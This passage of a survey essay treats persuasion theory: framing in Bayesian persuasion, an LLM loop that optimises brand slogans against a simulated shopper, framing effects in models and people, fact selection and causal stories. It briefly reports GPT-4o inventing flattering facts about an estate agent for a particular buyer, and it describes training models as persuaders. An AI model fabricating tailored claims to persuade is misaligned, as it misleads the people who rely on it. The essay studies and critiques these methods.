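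The size of an effect on a model receiver is therefore a poor guide to its size in people. It changes several-fold from one small model to another, and o3's results in the experiment by Moore and colleagues show that it can change just as much when people replace a bot. The ranking of methods may not carry over either, because people and models responded differently to the calculations. The readiness to accept an unverified stated policy, which He and colleagues exposed, seems most likely to carry over, since people were also impressed by unchecked calculations. Experimenters could test this directly by paying people to act on a model's recommendations, as Fréchette and colleagues paid their receivers, and comparing a policy that the model only states with one that the experimenters enforce.

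## Framing: wording that moves beliefs without information

So far, the prosecutor could change the judge's mind only by making his report depend on whether the defendant was guilty. Suppose he also opens every trial with the same speech about rising crime, whether or not the defendant is guilty. By Bayes' rule, the speech should not change the judge's belief. If it still makes her think guilt is more likely, it is a frame, meaning wording that the sender chooses before he knows the state and that shifts the receiver's belief anyway.

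The best-known evidence that such wording matters is a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, which Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) summarise in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*. A disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. People tend to choose the certain option. But when the same outcomes are described as deaths, so that the first programme "lets 400 people die" and the second has a one-in-three chance that nobody dies, people tend to gamble. Researchers have since found similar effects in medicine, shopping and politics. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 1998 meta-analysis by Anton Kühberger in which the effects were robust but moderate in size.

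### Adding a frame to Bayesian persuasion

Dütting and colleagues put the frame at the start of the persuasion game:

1. The sender chooses a frame c. It gives the receiver a starting belief μ_c, which may differ from the true prior μ₀. The sender can choose the frame but can't change what it does to the receiver.
2. The sender commits to a signalling scheme π, learns the state ω and sends a message s.
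3. The receiver updates by Bayes' rule, but from μ_c:

μ_c(ω|s) = μ_c(ω) π(s|ω) / Σ_ω′ μ_c(ω′) π(s|ω′)

4. She takes the action a(c, s) that is best for her given this belief.

The sender's expected payoff is

U(c, π) = Σ_ω μ₀(ω) Σ_s π(s|ω) u_S(a(c, s), ω)

Here the true prior comes back in. The frame changes how the receiver reacts to each message, but not how often each state occurs.

If the sender used one speech for the guilty and another for the innocent, the speech would be a signal that the judge could learn from in the ordinary way. The sender also gains nothing by choosing a frame at random, since the average payoff from several frames can't be higher than the payoff from the best one.

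### A small push on the judge

In the courtroom example that Dütting and colleagues use, 33 in 100 defendants are guilty and the judge knows this. The prosecutor is stuck with an old scheme that recommends conviction for every guilty defendant and for half of the innocent ones. (The paper's text swaps the two states. As printed, the prosecutor would get 16.5 convictions in 100 with or without the frame, so only this version fits the paper's numbers.)

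If the judge starts with a probability of guilt p, her posterior after "convict" is

p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p)

which reaches 0.5 when p is 1/3. At 0.33 it is 0.496, so she acquits everyone. If an opening speech raises her starting belief to 1/3, she follows every recommendation to convict, and the conviction rate jumps from 0 to 66.5 percent. The speech has moved her belief by a third of a percentage point.

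Lin attributes the jump to the receiver's choice of action. A small change in the frame changes the posterior slightly, which can tip the receiver into a different action and make a large difference to the sender. With a fixed scheme, such a jump almost always exists somewhere unless every message rules out some state. Framing can change the posterior only when the signal leaves some doubt. If the prosecutor's report were perfectly honest, "convict" would make the judge certain of guilt whatever she believed before, unless she had already ruled it out.

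The jump makes the speech look more powerful than it is. A prosecutor who could revise his scheme would recommend conviction for 49.3 percent of the innocent instead of 50, and would get 66 convictions in 100 with no speech at all. The speech would then be worth half a conviction. In general, if the judge starts from a belief p below 0.5, his best scheme recommends conviction for a share p/(1 − p) of the innocent, and his conviction rate is 0.33 + 0.67p/(1 − p):

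| Judge's starting belief in guilt | Convictions in 100, old scheme | Convictions in 100, best scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 61.7 |
| 0.33 (the truth) | 0 | 66.0 |
| 1/3 | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| 0.40 | 66.5 | 77.7 |
| 0.45 | 66.5 | 87.8 |
| 0.50 | 66.5 | 100 |

The last column rises smoothly. Dütting and colleagues prove that, in general, when the sender chooses the best scheme for each belief, his payoff is a continuous function of that belief, as long as the receiver doesn't rule out any state.

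A frame that raises the belief from 0.33 to 0.40 multiplies the odds the judge assigns to guilt by 1.35. Her posterior odds after any message are then 1.35 times too high, so she convicts when the correct probability of guilt is only 0.425. For the prosecutor, this has the same effect as lowering the standard of proof to 0.425. The prosecutor's best success rate is still the prior divided by the required belief, here 0.33/0.425, or 77.7 percent.

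Dütting and colleagues argue that continuity makes the sender's plan robust to mistakes about what a frame does, but their guarantee assumes either that the receiver follows recommendations that are very slightly bad for her or that the sender leaves a margin. Without either, a prosecutor who designs the scheme for a judge who starts at exactly 0.40 gets nothing if she really starts at 0.399, because a recommendation to convict leaves her belief just below 0.5. If he designs for 0.39 instead, he still gets 75.8 convictions, about two fewer than the best, and is safe against an error of one percentage point.

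### Searching for the best frame

There are too many possible slogans for a sender to work out the payoff from each and pick the best. Dütting and colleagues therefore first consider an easier problem, in which the sender chooses the receiver's starting belief directly instead of choosing a slogan.

Even then, the problem is NP-hard if the scheme is fixed, because one starting belief has to work for every message. Suppose there are 50 messages and the receiver either buys or doesn't. For any pattern of responses, such as "buy after messages 1, 4 and 7 only", the sender's payoff is a fixed number, and a computer can quickly check whether some starting belief produces the pattern. But there are 2⁵⁰ patterns, or about a quadrillion. The proof shows that a method for solving this problem would also solve a kind of game in which a leader commits to a strategy before meeting a follower of unknown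 type. The starting belief corresponds to the leader's strategy, and each message to a type of follower. As with cheap talk, the theorem rules out only fast methods that get very close to the best payoff.

Choosing the frame and the scheme together is easier, even though the obedience constraints now multiply two unknowns, the belief and the scheme, and so are no longer linear. If one draws a moderate number n of states at random from the best belief, the sample frequencies are usually close enough to that belief for the same scheme to work almost as well. One can therefore find a near-optimal solution by trying every belief whose probabilities are all multiples of 1/n and solving a linear programme for each. With four states, three actions and a tolerance of 0.1 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1, n is about 440 and there are about 14 million beliefs to try. The running time is quasi-polynomial,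 meaning it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but far more slowly than an exponential. It is not known whether an exact solution is hard to find.

The tolerance limits the receiver's loss from following a recommendation, multiplied by the chance that she receives it, so it still allows a rare message to recommend something she would clearly refuse. Dütting and colleagues reply that under mild conditions the sender can tighten the constraints and lose only a little.

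### Slogans for a clothing brand

To search over actual wording, Dütting and colleagues invented Himalaya, a brand known for sturdy mountain gear that wants to sell outerwear to people who mainly care about looking good. Each product is either chic or functional, and either durable or not. The frame is a slogan and a description for the whole range. The signal is either no advertisement or an advertisement for a particular product, with or without a discount. Shoppers can learn about a product from the discounts if the brand's policy ties them to the kind of product.

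The search is a loop:

1. A language model writes a slogan of up to ten words and a description of up to 100.
2. GPT-5.2, told to answer as a typical shopper in the target group, reads the text and gives a probability for each of the four kinds of product.
3. A linear programme finds the best discount policy for those beliefs and calculates the brand's payoff.
4. Another model call compares the text with the facts about the brand and gives it 0, 0.5 or 1 for accuracy. The brand's payoff times this score is the text's total.
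5. The writing model gets the total, the reasons behind the scores, a comparison with its last attempt and the best text so far. It then tries again.

The researchers ran this with GPT-5.2 and with Claude Sonnet 4 as the writer. Both models started from the outdoor brand Patagonia's real slogan "Build the best product" and its description of a waterproof jacket, and both ended with a higher score. GPT-5.2 made light edits and arrived at "Where style meets substance." Claude made bigger changes from round to round and did better with "City Sharp. Mountain Ready." The researchers note that Patagonia's own text probably suits its usual customers.

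The accuracy check addresses a problem from an earlier case study with GPT-4o, which Lin shows in his slides. The frame was an estate agent's description of himself. For Henry, a buyer who liked hiking and wanted a house near trails, the model wrote that the agent specialised in homes for "outdoor enthusiasts like you" and added sentences that were not in the agent's profile. For another buyer, it described the agent differently. The new checker penalises invented facts, but it is also instructed to "be generous" with plausible marketing claims.

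To test whether GPT-5.2 judges slogans as people do, the researchers showed Patagonia's text to 55 people on Prolific, a site for recruiting research participants. People are bad at dividing 100 percent among four possibilities, so the researchers asked them to compare two kinds of product at a time and say which was more likely. They fitted a standard statistical model to the answers to get four probabilities. GPT-5.2's estimates, averaged over ten runs, were very close to the participants'. Claude's were further off but ranked the four kinds in the same order, and the brand's calculated payoff was similar with all three sets of beliefs.

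This is encouraging but thin evidence for the whole loop. The participants saw only the starting text, not the optimised slogans, which were chosen because GPT-5.2 reacted well to them. If GPT-5.2 misjudges some slogans, the search will tend to find those. The participants also answered on behalf of an imagined shopper, much as the model did, so the comparison doesn't test what real shoppers believe.

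Another weakness of the pairwise method is that it measures how many people agree, not how sure each person is. If every participant thought chic products were more likely than functional ones, at 55 to 45, all of them would pick "chic" and the fitted model would put its probability near 100%. A close match between the fitted probabilities and GPT-5.2's may be partly luck.

According to the paper's own payoff table, the brand would do best if these shoppers were certain that everything was chic and durable, because they would then buy the whole range at full price. The paper instead describes the brand's ideal belief as one concentrated on "functional and durable", but these shoppers lose heavily when they buy functional clothes, even on sale. Only 35 percent of the range is chic, according to the brand's prior (which also came from a language model), so the best frame for the brand would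 badly mislead shoppers.

Finally, the descriptions contain facts. GPT-5.2's mentions recycled nylon and waterproofing, which are true of the whole range. These facts don't distinguish one Himalaya jacket from another, but a shopper who didn't know them learns something about the brand. *Framing Matters* (2026) criticises research on language models for mixing up framing with persuasion and with changes in the facts. The case study mixes them too, so even a successful slogan would not show how much of the effect came from the wording alone.

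### Beliefs or preferences

The disease problem states the probabilities, so it is hard to see which belief the wording could change. The usual explanation is Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point, and that they avoid risk when choosing between gains but seek it when choosing between losses. On this account, the frame changes what people want.

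Dütting and colleagues nevertheless let frames act only on beliefs. They cite an experiment by Ellingsen and colleagues in which people played the same Prisoner's Dilemma under different names, such as "Community Game" and "Stock Market Game", and behaved differently depending on the name. The results fit the idea that a name changes what players expect of each other. This supports the model only indirectly, because a shopper who reads a slogan has no other player to coordinate with.

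In the courtroom, verdicts alone can't show whether a speech changed the judge's beliefs or her attitude to wrongful convictions. She convicts if her odds of guilt after the report are at least as high as the ratio of how much she minds a wrongful conviction to how much she minds a wrongful acquittal. A speech that made her mind wrongful convictions 1.5 percent less would therefore produce the same verdicts as one that raised her starting belief in guilt from 0.33 to 1/3. The prosecutor doesn't need to know which change his speech causes, but a researcher could find out by asking the judge for her probability of guilt as well as her verdict. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, because crime statistics could correct a mistaken belief but not a changed attitude to wrongful convictions.

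A third explanation is attention, which *Framing Matters* lists alongside loss aversion and psychological distance. A loss frame might make people look for different information. Chandramouli and Gernand describe a test of this in which Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Kühberger tracked what people chose to read in the disease problem. People searched the same way under both frames, even where the frame changed their choice.

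### Receivers who resist a frame

The receiver in this model never considers why the sender chose this frame. A judge who knows that every trial opens with the same speech could try to subtract its effect, much as shareholders subtract a manager's usual exaggeration. If she succeeded, the speech would be useless. But she may not know how much the speech has moved her, whereas shareholders know the manager's bias.

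Two recent experiments tested weaker defences, careful reasoning and further reading. Neither told its subjects that someone had chosen the wording to sway them.

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 language models and 360 people the same choices between gambles, worded as gains or as losses. Reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, hardly reacted to the wording and mostly chose the option with the higher expected payoff. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1, reacted strongly, considerably more than people did. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning explains this difference. A model that calculates the expected payoff gets the same number under either wording, so the wording gives it no reason to choose differently.

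Chandramouli and Gernand tested six models that answered without a reasoning step. The models chose between a safe and a risky option in four scenarios about a disease, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Before choosing, a model could open a limited number of seven cards with details such as cost, timing and worst case. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option under gain wording than under loss wording:

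| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |

In most models, the cards removed much of the effect. One reason may be that they contained both wordings, since the benefits card described what would be saved and the worst-case card described what would be lost. But most of the details also made the risky option less attractive. The models already chose the safe option nearly every time under gain wording, so these details would narrow the gap even in a model that was as sensitive to wording as before. The prompt also changed when cards were available. GPT-4o-mini's gap grew again as it read more, so more reading is not a reliable defence.

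The researchers gave the same scenarios to 198 students. When students had opened at most one card, they chose the safe option 19 percentage points more often in the gain scenarios than in the loss scenarios, but there was no clear difference when they had opened more. Reading more cards may not explain this change, because the students chose how many cards to open, always saw the gain scenarios first, and never saw the same scenario in both wordings.

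Ordinary language sometimes brings receivers closer to the theory. *Predicting Decisions in Language Based Persuasion Games* (2020) reports an experiment in which people who received verbal messages behaved more like the players in the theoretical equilibrium than people who received numerical ones.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

The search for slogans depends on a model that can predict how people will react. Ge and colleagues found that the models' own choices predicted people's choices poorly. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of only 0.42 between its choices and people's. Reasoning models resembled people less than conversational models did, so better reasoning may make a model a worse stand-in for people if it gives its own choice instead of predicting theirs.

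In the slogan study, GPT-5.2 had the different task of predicting what a shopper described to it would believe. A model that isn't affected by frames may still be able to predict, from its training text, how they affect others. So the low correlation doesn't refute Dütting and colleagues, but it does show that a model standing in for people needs a description of those people.

One way to do this is a persona, such as "a cautious judge who sticks to first impressions". Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, tried giving the model an equation instead. One of their equations is David Grether's model of how people misuse evidence. For two states it can be written as

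posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the defendant is guilty, divided by its probability if he is innocent. Bayes' rule is the case where α and β are both 1. If α is below 1, the receiver pays too little attention to what she believed before, and if β is below 1, she makes too little of the evidence.

Small departures from Bayesian updating matter a great deal to a sender who has tuned his scheme for a Bayesian. In the original courtroom, "convict" only just persuades a Bayesian judge. A judge with β = 0.8 and α = 1 who hears it reaches only a 0.46 probability of guilt, so she acquits everyone. Under the same equation, framing that multiplies the prior odds by k multiplies the posterior odds by only k^α, so it has less effect on a judge who neglects her prior.

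Cheng and colleagues tested the method on trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, whose published records run from 1674 to 1913. A language model split each trial into pieces of evidence and rated their strength. Other models then acted as the court and received the evidence in three rounds, either strongest first or weakest first. The order adds no facts, so it is a kind of frame. Every model was more inclined to convict when the strongest evidence came first, even when instructed to follow Bayes' rule.

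The larger models did respond to the equations. After the strongest third of the evidence, GPT-5 convicted in 87 percent of trials when instructed to follow Bayes' rule, but in 26 percent when instructed to move only half as far from the prior. The prior was 0.5, and a belief that moves half as far from 0.5 stays on the same side of it, so a court with a conviction threshold of 0.5 would have reached the same verdicts under both instructions. GPT-5 apparently used a higher threshold. The equations specify how to update a belief but leave the threshold for conviction up to the model.

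The most direct comparison with human decisions uses court verdicts. For each of 446 court sessions, the researchers estimated the α, β and conviction threshold that best fitted the recorded verdicts. They then gave models the values for ten randomly chosen sessions and counted how often the models reached the same verdict as the court. Claude Sonnet 4 matched 80.2 percent of verdicts with the equation and 71.1 percent with a persona. GPT-5.4 matched 78.2 percent with the equation and 73.6 percent with a persona. Two Llama models matched slightly more verdicts with the persona.

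These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers took the values from the same sessions they used for the test. Fitting the values on half of a session's trials and predicting the other half would be fairer. Whether 80 percent is good also depends on how many of the trials ended in conviction, since a program that always answered "guilty" would match all of those. The researchers also treat the fitted values as traits of a judge, although juries gave the verdicts. Still, the test suggests that a few numbers estimated from past decisions can represent a group of receivers better than a description in words.

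Such simulated receivers can help train persuaders as well as predict people. Cheng and colleagues trained three small models as prosecutors, some against Bayesian courts only and some against a mixture of Bayesian and biased ones. The prosecutors trained on the mixture changed beliefs 2.5 to 12 percent more than the others, even when the receiver was GPT-5-mini, which was not used in training. They learned to stress causal links between pieces of evidence, anticipate objections and handle weak evidence more carefully.

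## Argument: choosing true facts and supplying explanations

An opening speech about rising crime contains nothing about the defendant. The prosecutor can also influence the judge with true statements about the case itself, even if they all come from a file the judge has already read. This works because reading a file is easier than working out everything that follows from it. The standard models leave out this difference, since their receiver immediately sees everything her information implies.

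### A case with three facts

Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, states the sender's task as a precise problem. It starts from a list of possible worlds with their probabilities, a claim the sender wants the receiver to believe, a collection of facts, and a threshold p. Each fact rules out some of the worlds. The problem is to find out whether there is a selection R of the facts for which

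P(claim | all the facts in R) ≥ p

Suppose the crime is a burglary, the judge's prior is 0.3 and she convicts at 0.5. The file contains three true facts: the burglar wore a red coat, the defendant owns a red coat, and a local mill gave every man in town a red coat that winter, which they all wear. Before anyone opens the file, 1,000 cases of this kind would divide like this:

| Situation | Guilty | Innocent |
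|---|---|---|
| The mill gave every man a red coat | 6 | 14 |
| No gift; the burglar wore red and the defendant owns a red coat | 30 | 7 |
| No gift; only the burglar has a red coat | 0 | 63 |
| No gift; only the defendant has a red coat | 0 | 63 |
| No gift; neither has a red coat | 264 | 553 |

If the prosecutor mentions only the burglar's coat, 36 guilty and 84 innocent defendants remain possible, so the judge's belief stays at 0.3. The same happens if he mentions only the defendant's coat. If he mentions both, 36 guilty and 21 innocent defendants remain, so her belief rises to 0.63 and she convicts. Once someone reminds her of the mill, the numbers fall to 6 and 14, and her belief returns to 0.3.

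None of these facts changes the probability of guilt by itself, so the prosecutor can't find the persuasive pair by rating each fact separately and keeping the favourable ones. He has to try combinations, and their number grows from eight with three facts to about a trillion with 40.

The judge in this definition updates on the facts she hears and ignores that the prosecutor chose them. In a disclosure game, a suspicious receiver forces the sender to reveal nearly everything, but that receiver knows what kind of evidence to ask for. The judge would first have to think to ask how common red coats are.

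### How hard the search is

Wojtowicz argues that the problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard but anyone can quickly check a proposed answer. He compares persuasive arguments to mathematical proofs, which are also easier to check than to find. In his view, this helps explain why people adopt other people's arguments instead of working out their own, and why law and public relations need so much skilled labour.

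A correct proof stays correct whatever else turns out to be true, but a new fact can undo this kind of argument, even after the judge has checked that the two coats make guilt 63 percent likely.

*Complexity Results of Persuasion* (Grastien, 2025) showed that Wojtowicz's original proof of NP-hardness was wrong. Wojtowicz had tried to translate a known hard puzzle, exact cover, into a persuasion problem. The task in exact cover is to choose groups from a list so that every item belongs to exactly one chosen group. The translation required only that no item belong to all the chosen groups, when it should have required that no two chosen groups overlap. For example, no number belongs to all three of the groups {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, but each pair shares one.

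The faulty proof also used a threshold of 1, a case Grastien shows is easy. A true fact can rule out worlds but can't restore ones already ruled out. So if any selection of facts makes the claim certain, the complete set does too, and the sender only has to test the complete set.

Grastien's own proof uses a threshold below 1, and a small courtroom version shows how it works. Three rival explanations would clear the defendant: a neighbour did it, a servant did it, or it was an accident. Fact A rules out the neighbour and the servant, B rules out the accident, and C rules out the servant and the accident. But for every rival that a fact rules out, it also rules out one minor version of the prosecutor's own story. Give each rival a weight of 10, each of the five minor versions a weight of 1, and guilt and innocence a further 35 each that no fact can remove:

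| Facts mentioned | Weight of guilt | Weight of innocence | Belief in guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 65 | 0.381 |
| A and B | 37 | 35 | 0.514 |
| A and C | 36 | 35 | 0.507 |
| A, B and C | 35 | 35 | 0.500 |

The prosecutor does best when he rules out each rival exactly once. If the judge's threshold is 37/72, or about 0.514, only the selection of A and B persuades the judge. With hundreds of rivals and facts, finding such a selection means solving the exact-cover problem, so persuasion is NP-hard.

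The table also shows that selecting facts gains the prosecutor little in these cases. Reading out the whole file gets him to 0.500, and the best selection gets him to 0.514. With n rivals, the gap in Grastien's construction is always below 1/(4(2n + 1)), which is about an eighth of a percentage point when n is 100. So the theorem shows that it can be hard to tell whether the sender can reach an exact threshold, but not that it is hard to get close.

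### From hardness to AI

The result gives little help in predicting how AI will change persuasion, although Wojtowicz offers it as a basis for doing so. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and it limits people and computers alike. Many ordinary cases are easy, as he points out. For example, if each fact is a separate measurement and the claim is that the average is high, the sender just reports the highest measurements. A typical sales pitch is probably closer to this than to exact cover.

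Lawyers and language models find arguments by recognising ones similar to those they have seen before, and the theorem has no bearing on how well that works. If they instead tried every combination of facts, a machine 1,000 times faster than a lawyer could handle only ten more facts. To measure how much a model lowers the cost of finding arguments, researchers would have to give lawyers and models the same files, then compare the arguments they find and how much each spends finding them.

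Receivers can use models too. To find a single omitted fact that overturns an argument, the judge's assistant can add the remaining facts one at a time. After the prosecutor has mentioned two facts out of 40, that takes at most 38 tests. Each test still requires judging how a new fact changes the meaning of the others, and models do this imperfectly. Cheng and colleagues looked at Old Bailey trials in which the pieces of evidence were roughly independent, which makes them easy to combine. Even there, large models' stated beliefs correlated only moderately with the results of Bayes' rule, and small models did worse. (The calculation relied on another model's ratings of the evidence, so some of the mismatch may come from those.)

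### Supplying an explanation

The sender can also leave all the facts on the table and propose a way to read them. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, call such a reading a model: it states how likely the known data would be in each state. Their receiver can judge explanations but can't invent them. From those on offer, she adopts the one that makes the data h most likely, given her prior μ₀. The fit of model m is

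P(h | m) = Σ_ω μ₀(ω) π_m(h | ω)

and after choosing a model she updates by Bayes' rule as usual.

In their main example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor wants to predict the sixth. She starts out thinking that every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and that the same rate applied all along, which is in fact true. The entrepreneur suggests that "this time is different": at some point the success rate changed, and only the companies since then count. Her options are:

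| Which companies count | Probability of the record | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 1.7% | 57% |
| The last four | 2.5% | 67% |
| The last three | 8.3% | 80% |
| The last two | 2.8% | 75% |
| Only the last | 1.7% | 67% |

The entrepreneur proposes that the last three count. This false model fits the record five times better than the truth, so the investor adopts it and puts the probability of success at 80 percent.

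She mistakenly ignores how plausible a change was before she saw the record and how many turning points the entrepreneur could have picked. Suppose she had initially thought a change 10 percent likely, with the four possible turning points equally probable. She would then predict 61 percent if she weighted all five models by Bayes' rule. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results still hold, though more weakly, when receivers average over models or distrust biased experts.

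Fit limits what the sender can achieve. By Bayes' rule, the receiver's posterior for a state is her prior times the probability of the data in that state, divided by the fit. Since that probability is at most 1,

posterior ≤ prior / fit

To bring the judge from 0.3 to 0.5, the prosecutor therefore needs a model with a fit of 0.6 or less that still fits at least as well as her own reading of the evidence. He can't do this if the evidence is so unsurprising to her that her own reading has a fit above 0.6. Schwartzstein and Sunderam give the example of a basketball player who makes one free throw. Nobody can convincingly present this as a sign of the next LeBron James, because ordinary players make free throws all the time.

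But a thick case file contains many details that were each unlikely in advance, so the judge's own interpretation fits it badly and the limit constrains the prosecutor little. More data may therefore not protect the judge. Likewise, a longer business record gives the entrepreneur more turning points to choose from.

A competing persuader can do more to protect the judge. The defence can argue that this evidence would have turned up whether or not the defendant was guilty. That model fits the evidence perfectly but gives her no information about his guilt, so she returns to her prior of 0.3 and acquits. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that competition tends to neutralise evidence, which harms the receiver when the evidence was informative. It also favours whoever wants her to keep her prior.

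### Presenting correlation as cause

*Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026) studies a receiver with much better data. She sees exactly how all the variables the sender mentions are related, and rejects any causal story that conflicts with what she sees. The sender chooses which variables to mention but can't falsify the data. A naive receiver accepts any story that fits the data, while a sophisticated one accepts that x causes y only if x causes y in every story that fits.

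Suppose a business school wants an employee to believe that an MBA raises pay. People with MBAs do earn more, which is enough to convince a naive employee. A sophisticated employee objects that high earners may be more likely to take the degree. The school then mentions job experience. In the data, experience is unrelated to having an MBA, but among people with the same pay, those without an MBA tend to have more experience. Two separate causes of pay would produce this pattern. Experience raises pay, so if high pay led people to take MBAs, MBA holders would have more experience on average, which they don't. The sophisticated employee therefore concludes that the degree raises pay.

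In the example, the MBA doesn't raise pay. Ability and social skills raise both a person's pay and the chance of getting an MBA. The school has shown only true data, and the employee has reasoned correctly about the variables she knows, but she goes wrong because she considers only explanations made up of those variables. She guards against reversed causation but not against a hidden common cause, which an economist would ask about first, so the label "sophisticated" overstates her reasoning.

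Burkovskaya and Starkov prove that one or two well-chosen extra variables are often enough to convince someone of a causal claim, but correcting a false claim can take far more. Suppose an employee wrongly believes that an MBA raises pay. If her employer tells her that ability affects both, she keeps her belief, because pay and MBAs are still correlated among equally able people. To change her mind, he also has to mention social skills and, in general, every other common cause, and there may be very many. Burkovskaya and Starkov think this is why the belief that immigration causes crime survives studies that find no overall effect.

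It can be easier to replace one false story with another. If the employer speaks first, he can mention a scholarship lottery, which affects who gets an MBA but is unrelated to pay. The data then seem to show that high pay leads to MBAs, and the employee loses interest in the degree. Mentioning the lottery doesn't work if the school has already told her about experience, because no story fits both sets of data until someone adds the common causes. Speaking first is an advantage here, whereas in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model a later speaker can win with a story that fits the data better, until someone claims, like the defence in the courtroom, that the data would have turned out the same in any case.

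A sophisticated receiver is firmly protected in one respect, because if y causes x, no selection of variables will convince her that x causes y. A naive receiver may come to believe that x causes y even if she starts out believing, correctly, that y causes x. The sender can correct some other error in her causal story and, once she discards the whole story, offer her a new one in which x causes y.

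Burkovskaya and Starkov cite experimental support for parts of both theories. Ambuehl and Thysen found that people are very good at rejecting causal models that conflict with the data, and Aina and Schneider found that many people rely only on the best-fitting model.

### One real review out of seven

*Predicting Decisions in Language Based Persuasion Games* reports an experiment in which people tried to persuade others by choosing which true facts to share. In each of ten rounds, an expert saw seven real Booking.com reviews of a hotel, with their scores, and sent the text of one review, without its score, to a decision-maker. She then chose either the hotel or staying at home. If she chose the hotel, she earned one of the seven scores, drawn at random, minus 8, and the expert earned a point. The expert couldn't invent anything, but he could make a mediocre hotel look good by sending its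 most favourable review.

Six of the ten hotels had an average score above 8 and were worth accepting. A simplified version of the game has an equilibrium in which the expert sends a review with a score above 8 whenever the hotel has one. Nine hotels have such a review, and their average score is still at least 8, so the decision-maker does well to accept all nine, just as the judge does well to convict when the prosecutor mixes innocent defendants with guilty ones. In the main data, from 408 pairs, decision-makers accepted 7.2 hotels on average. Experts exaggerated more as the game went on, and decision-makers became somewhat less willing to accept.

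Another 60 pairs played with numbers instead of text. The expert saw seven scores and sent one. Two weak hotels had scores above 8, and these experts were less likely to send one of those scores than experts who sent reviews were to send the matching review. Their decision-makers also accepted low scores more often than readers accepted the corresponding reviews. Both sides therefore played closer to the equilibrium with text.

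In two further versions, the expert saw both the reviews and the scores, but sent only a score in one and a review with its score in the other. In each, about 85 percent of experts sent a score above 8 for the two weak hotels, nearly the same as with text alone. So experts seem to have become bolder because they read the reviews, not because they sent words instead of numbers. Perhaps picking a real guest's praise feels less like exaggerating. Decision-makers who saw both text and score were better than those who saw only the text at refusing hotels when the score was between 7 and 8, which suggests that vague wording had helped the experts.

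### Predicting the reader's choice

In later experiments, simple programs played the expert. Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2023), in *Human Choice Prediction in Language-based Persuasion Games*, collected 87,204 decisions from 245 people through a mobile app. Each person faced six of twelve programs, and earned a point for accepting a good hotel or refusing a bad one. A "greedy" program always sent the hotel's best review. An "honest" one sent the best review of a good hotel and the worst review of a bad one. Others took the person's previous choices into account.

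To predict how people would respond to programs not in the training data, the researchers added simulated players. These players sometimes trusted the expert if past reviews had proved accurate, sometimes went by the text, sometimes chose at random, and got better with practice. Adding them raised the main prediction model's accuracy only from 82.6 to 83.6 percent overall, but from 53.7 to 60.8 percent on cases that had been hard for the model to predict. Training on simulated players alone gave 78.6 percent. Simulated players that didn't improve over time did not help.

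Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?*, used language models as the simulated players. A predictor trained on 512 players simulated by Qwen-2 72B did better than one trained on 110 real people, and training on 4,096 simulated players gave an accuracy of 79.1 percent. Predictors trained on players simulated by the other four models they tried did not match the one trained on real people. These accuracy figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because the study predicted people's responses to programs that did appear in the training data.

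A predictor trained on players who judged each review only by how positive it sounded already reached about 76.6 percent, so the text of the current review accounts for most of what these methods can predict. The rest seems to come from memory, since the language models (of the five tested) whose choices depended on past rounds as people's do produced better training data. Reacting to a review's tone as people do was no advantage. Predictors trained only on simulated players also gave less well-calibrated probabilities than those trained on people, which matters to anyone who uses the probabilities to choose a message. Adding real players to the training data largely fixed the calibration problem.

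Of the six programs in this part of the data, the greedy one persuaded both people and language models most often. About half the hotels were bad, so the honest program could win few acceptances beyond the good half. People found out after every round whether the hotel had been good, so they could have learned to discount a program that always sent praise. Evidently they didn't discount it enough for another of the six to overtake it, although a cleverer program might have done better still.

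## Cost: writing as evidence of effort and ability

Any applicant can write "I am very interested in your project", and an employer can't check whether it's true. She may still learn something from the rest of the letter. If it responds to the details of her job advertisement, the applicant must have read the advertisement and spent time on a reply. That effort is more worthwhile for someone with a good chance of getting the job and doing it well. Even if the employer believed none of its claims, a letter could therefore work like schooling in Spence's model, because only suitable applicants would find it worth writing.

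A language model writes such a reply in seconds for any applicant. Letters then take less effort for everyone, and the model may also improve some people's letters more than others'. These two effects harm the reader in different ways, though the second can also help her.

### A cheaper recommendation letter

*Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) gives an example in which making writing easier harms the writer. A professor knows whether each of his students is strong or typical, and half of them are strong. Writing a weak letter takes him no effort, while writing a strong one takes effort equivalent to a loss of 4. An employer gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 2 by hiring a typical one, so she hires only if she is at least two-thirds sure that the student is strong. The professor gets 10 if she hires a strong student, 6 if she hires a typical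 one, and 0 if she hires nobody.

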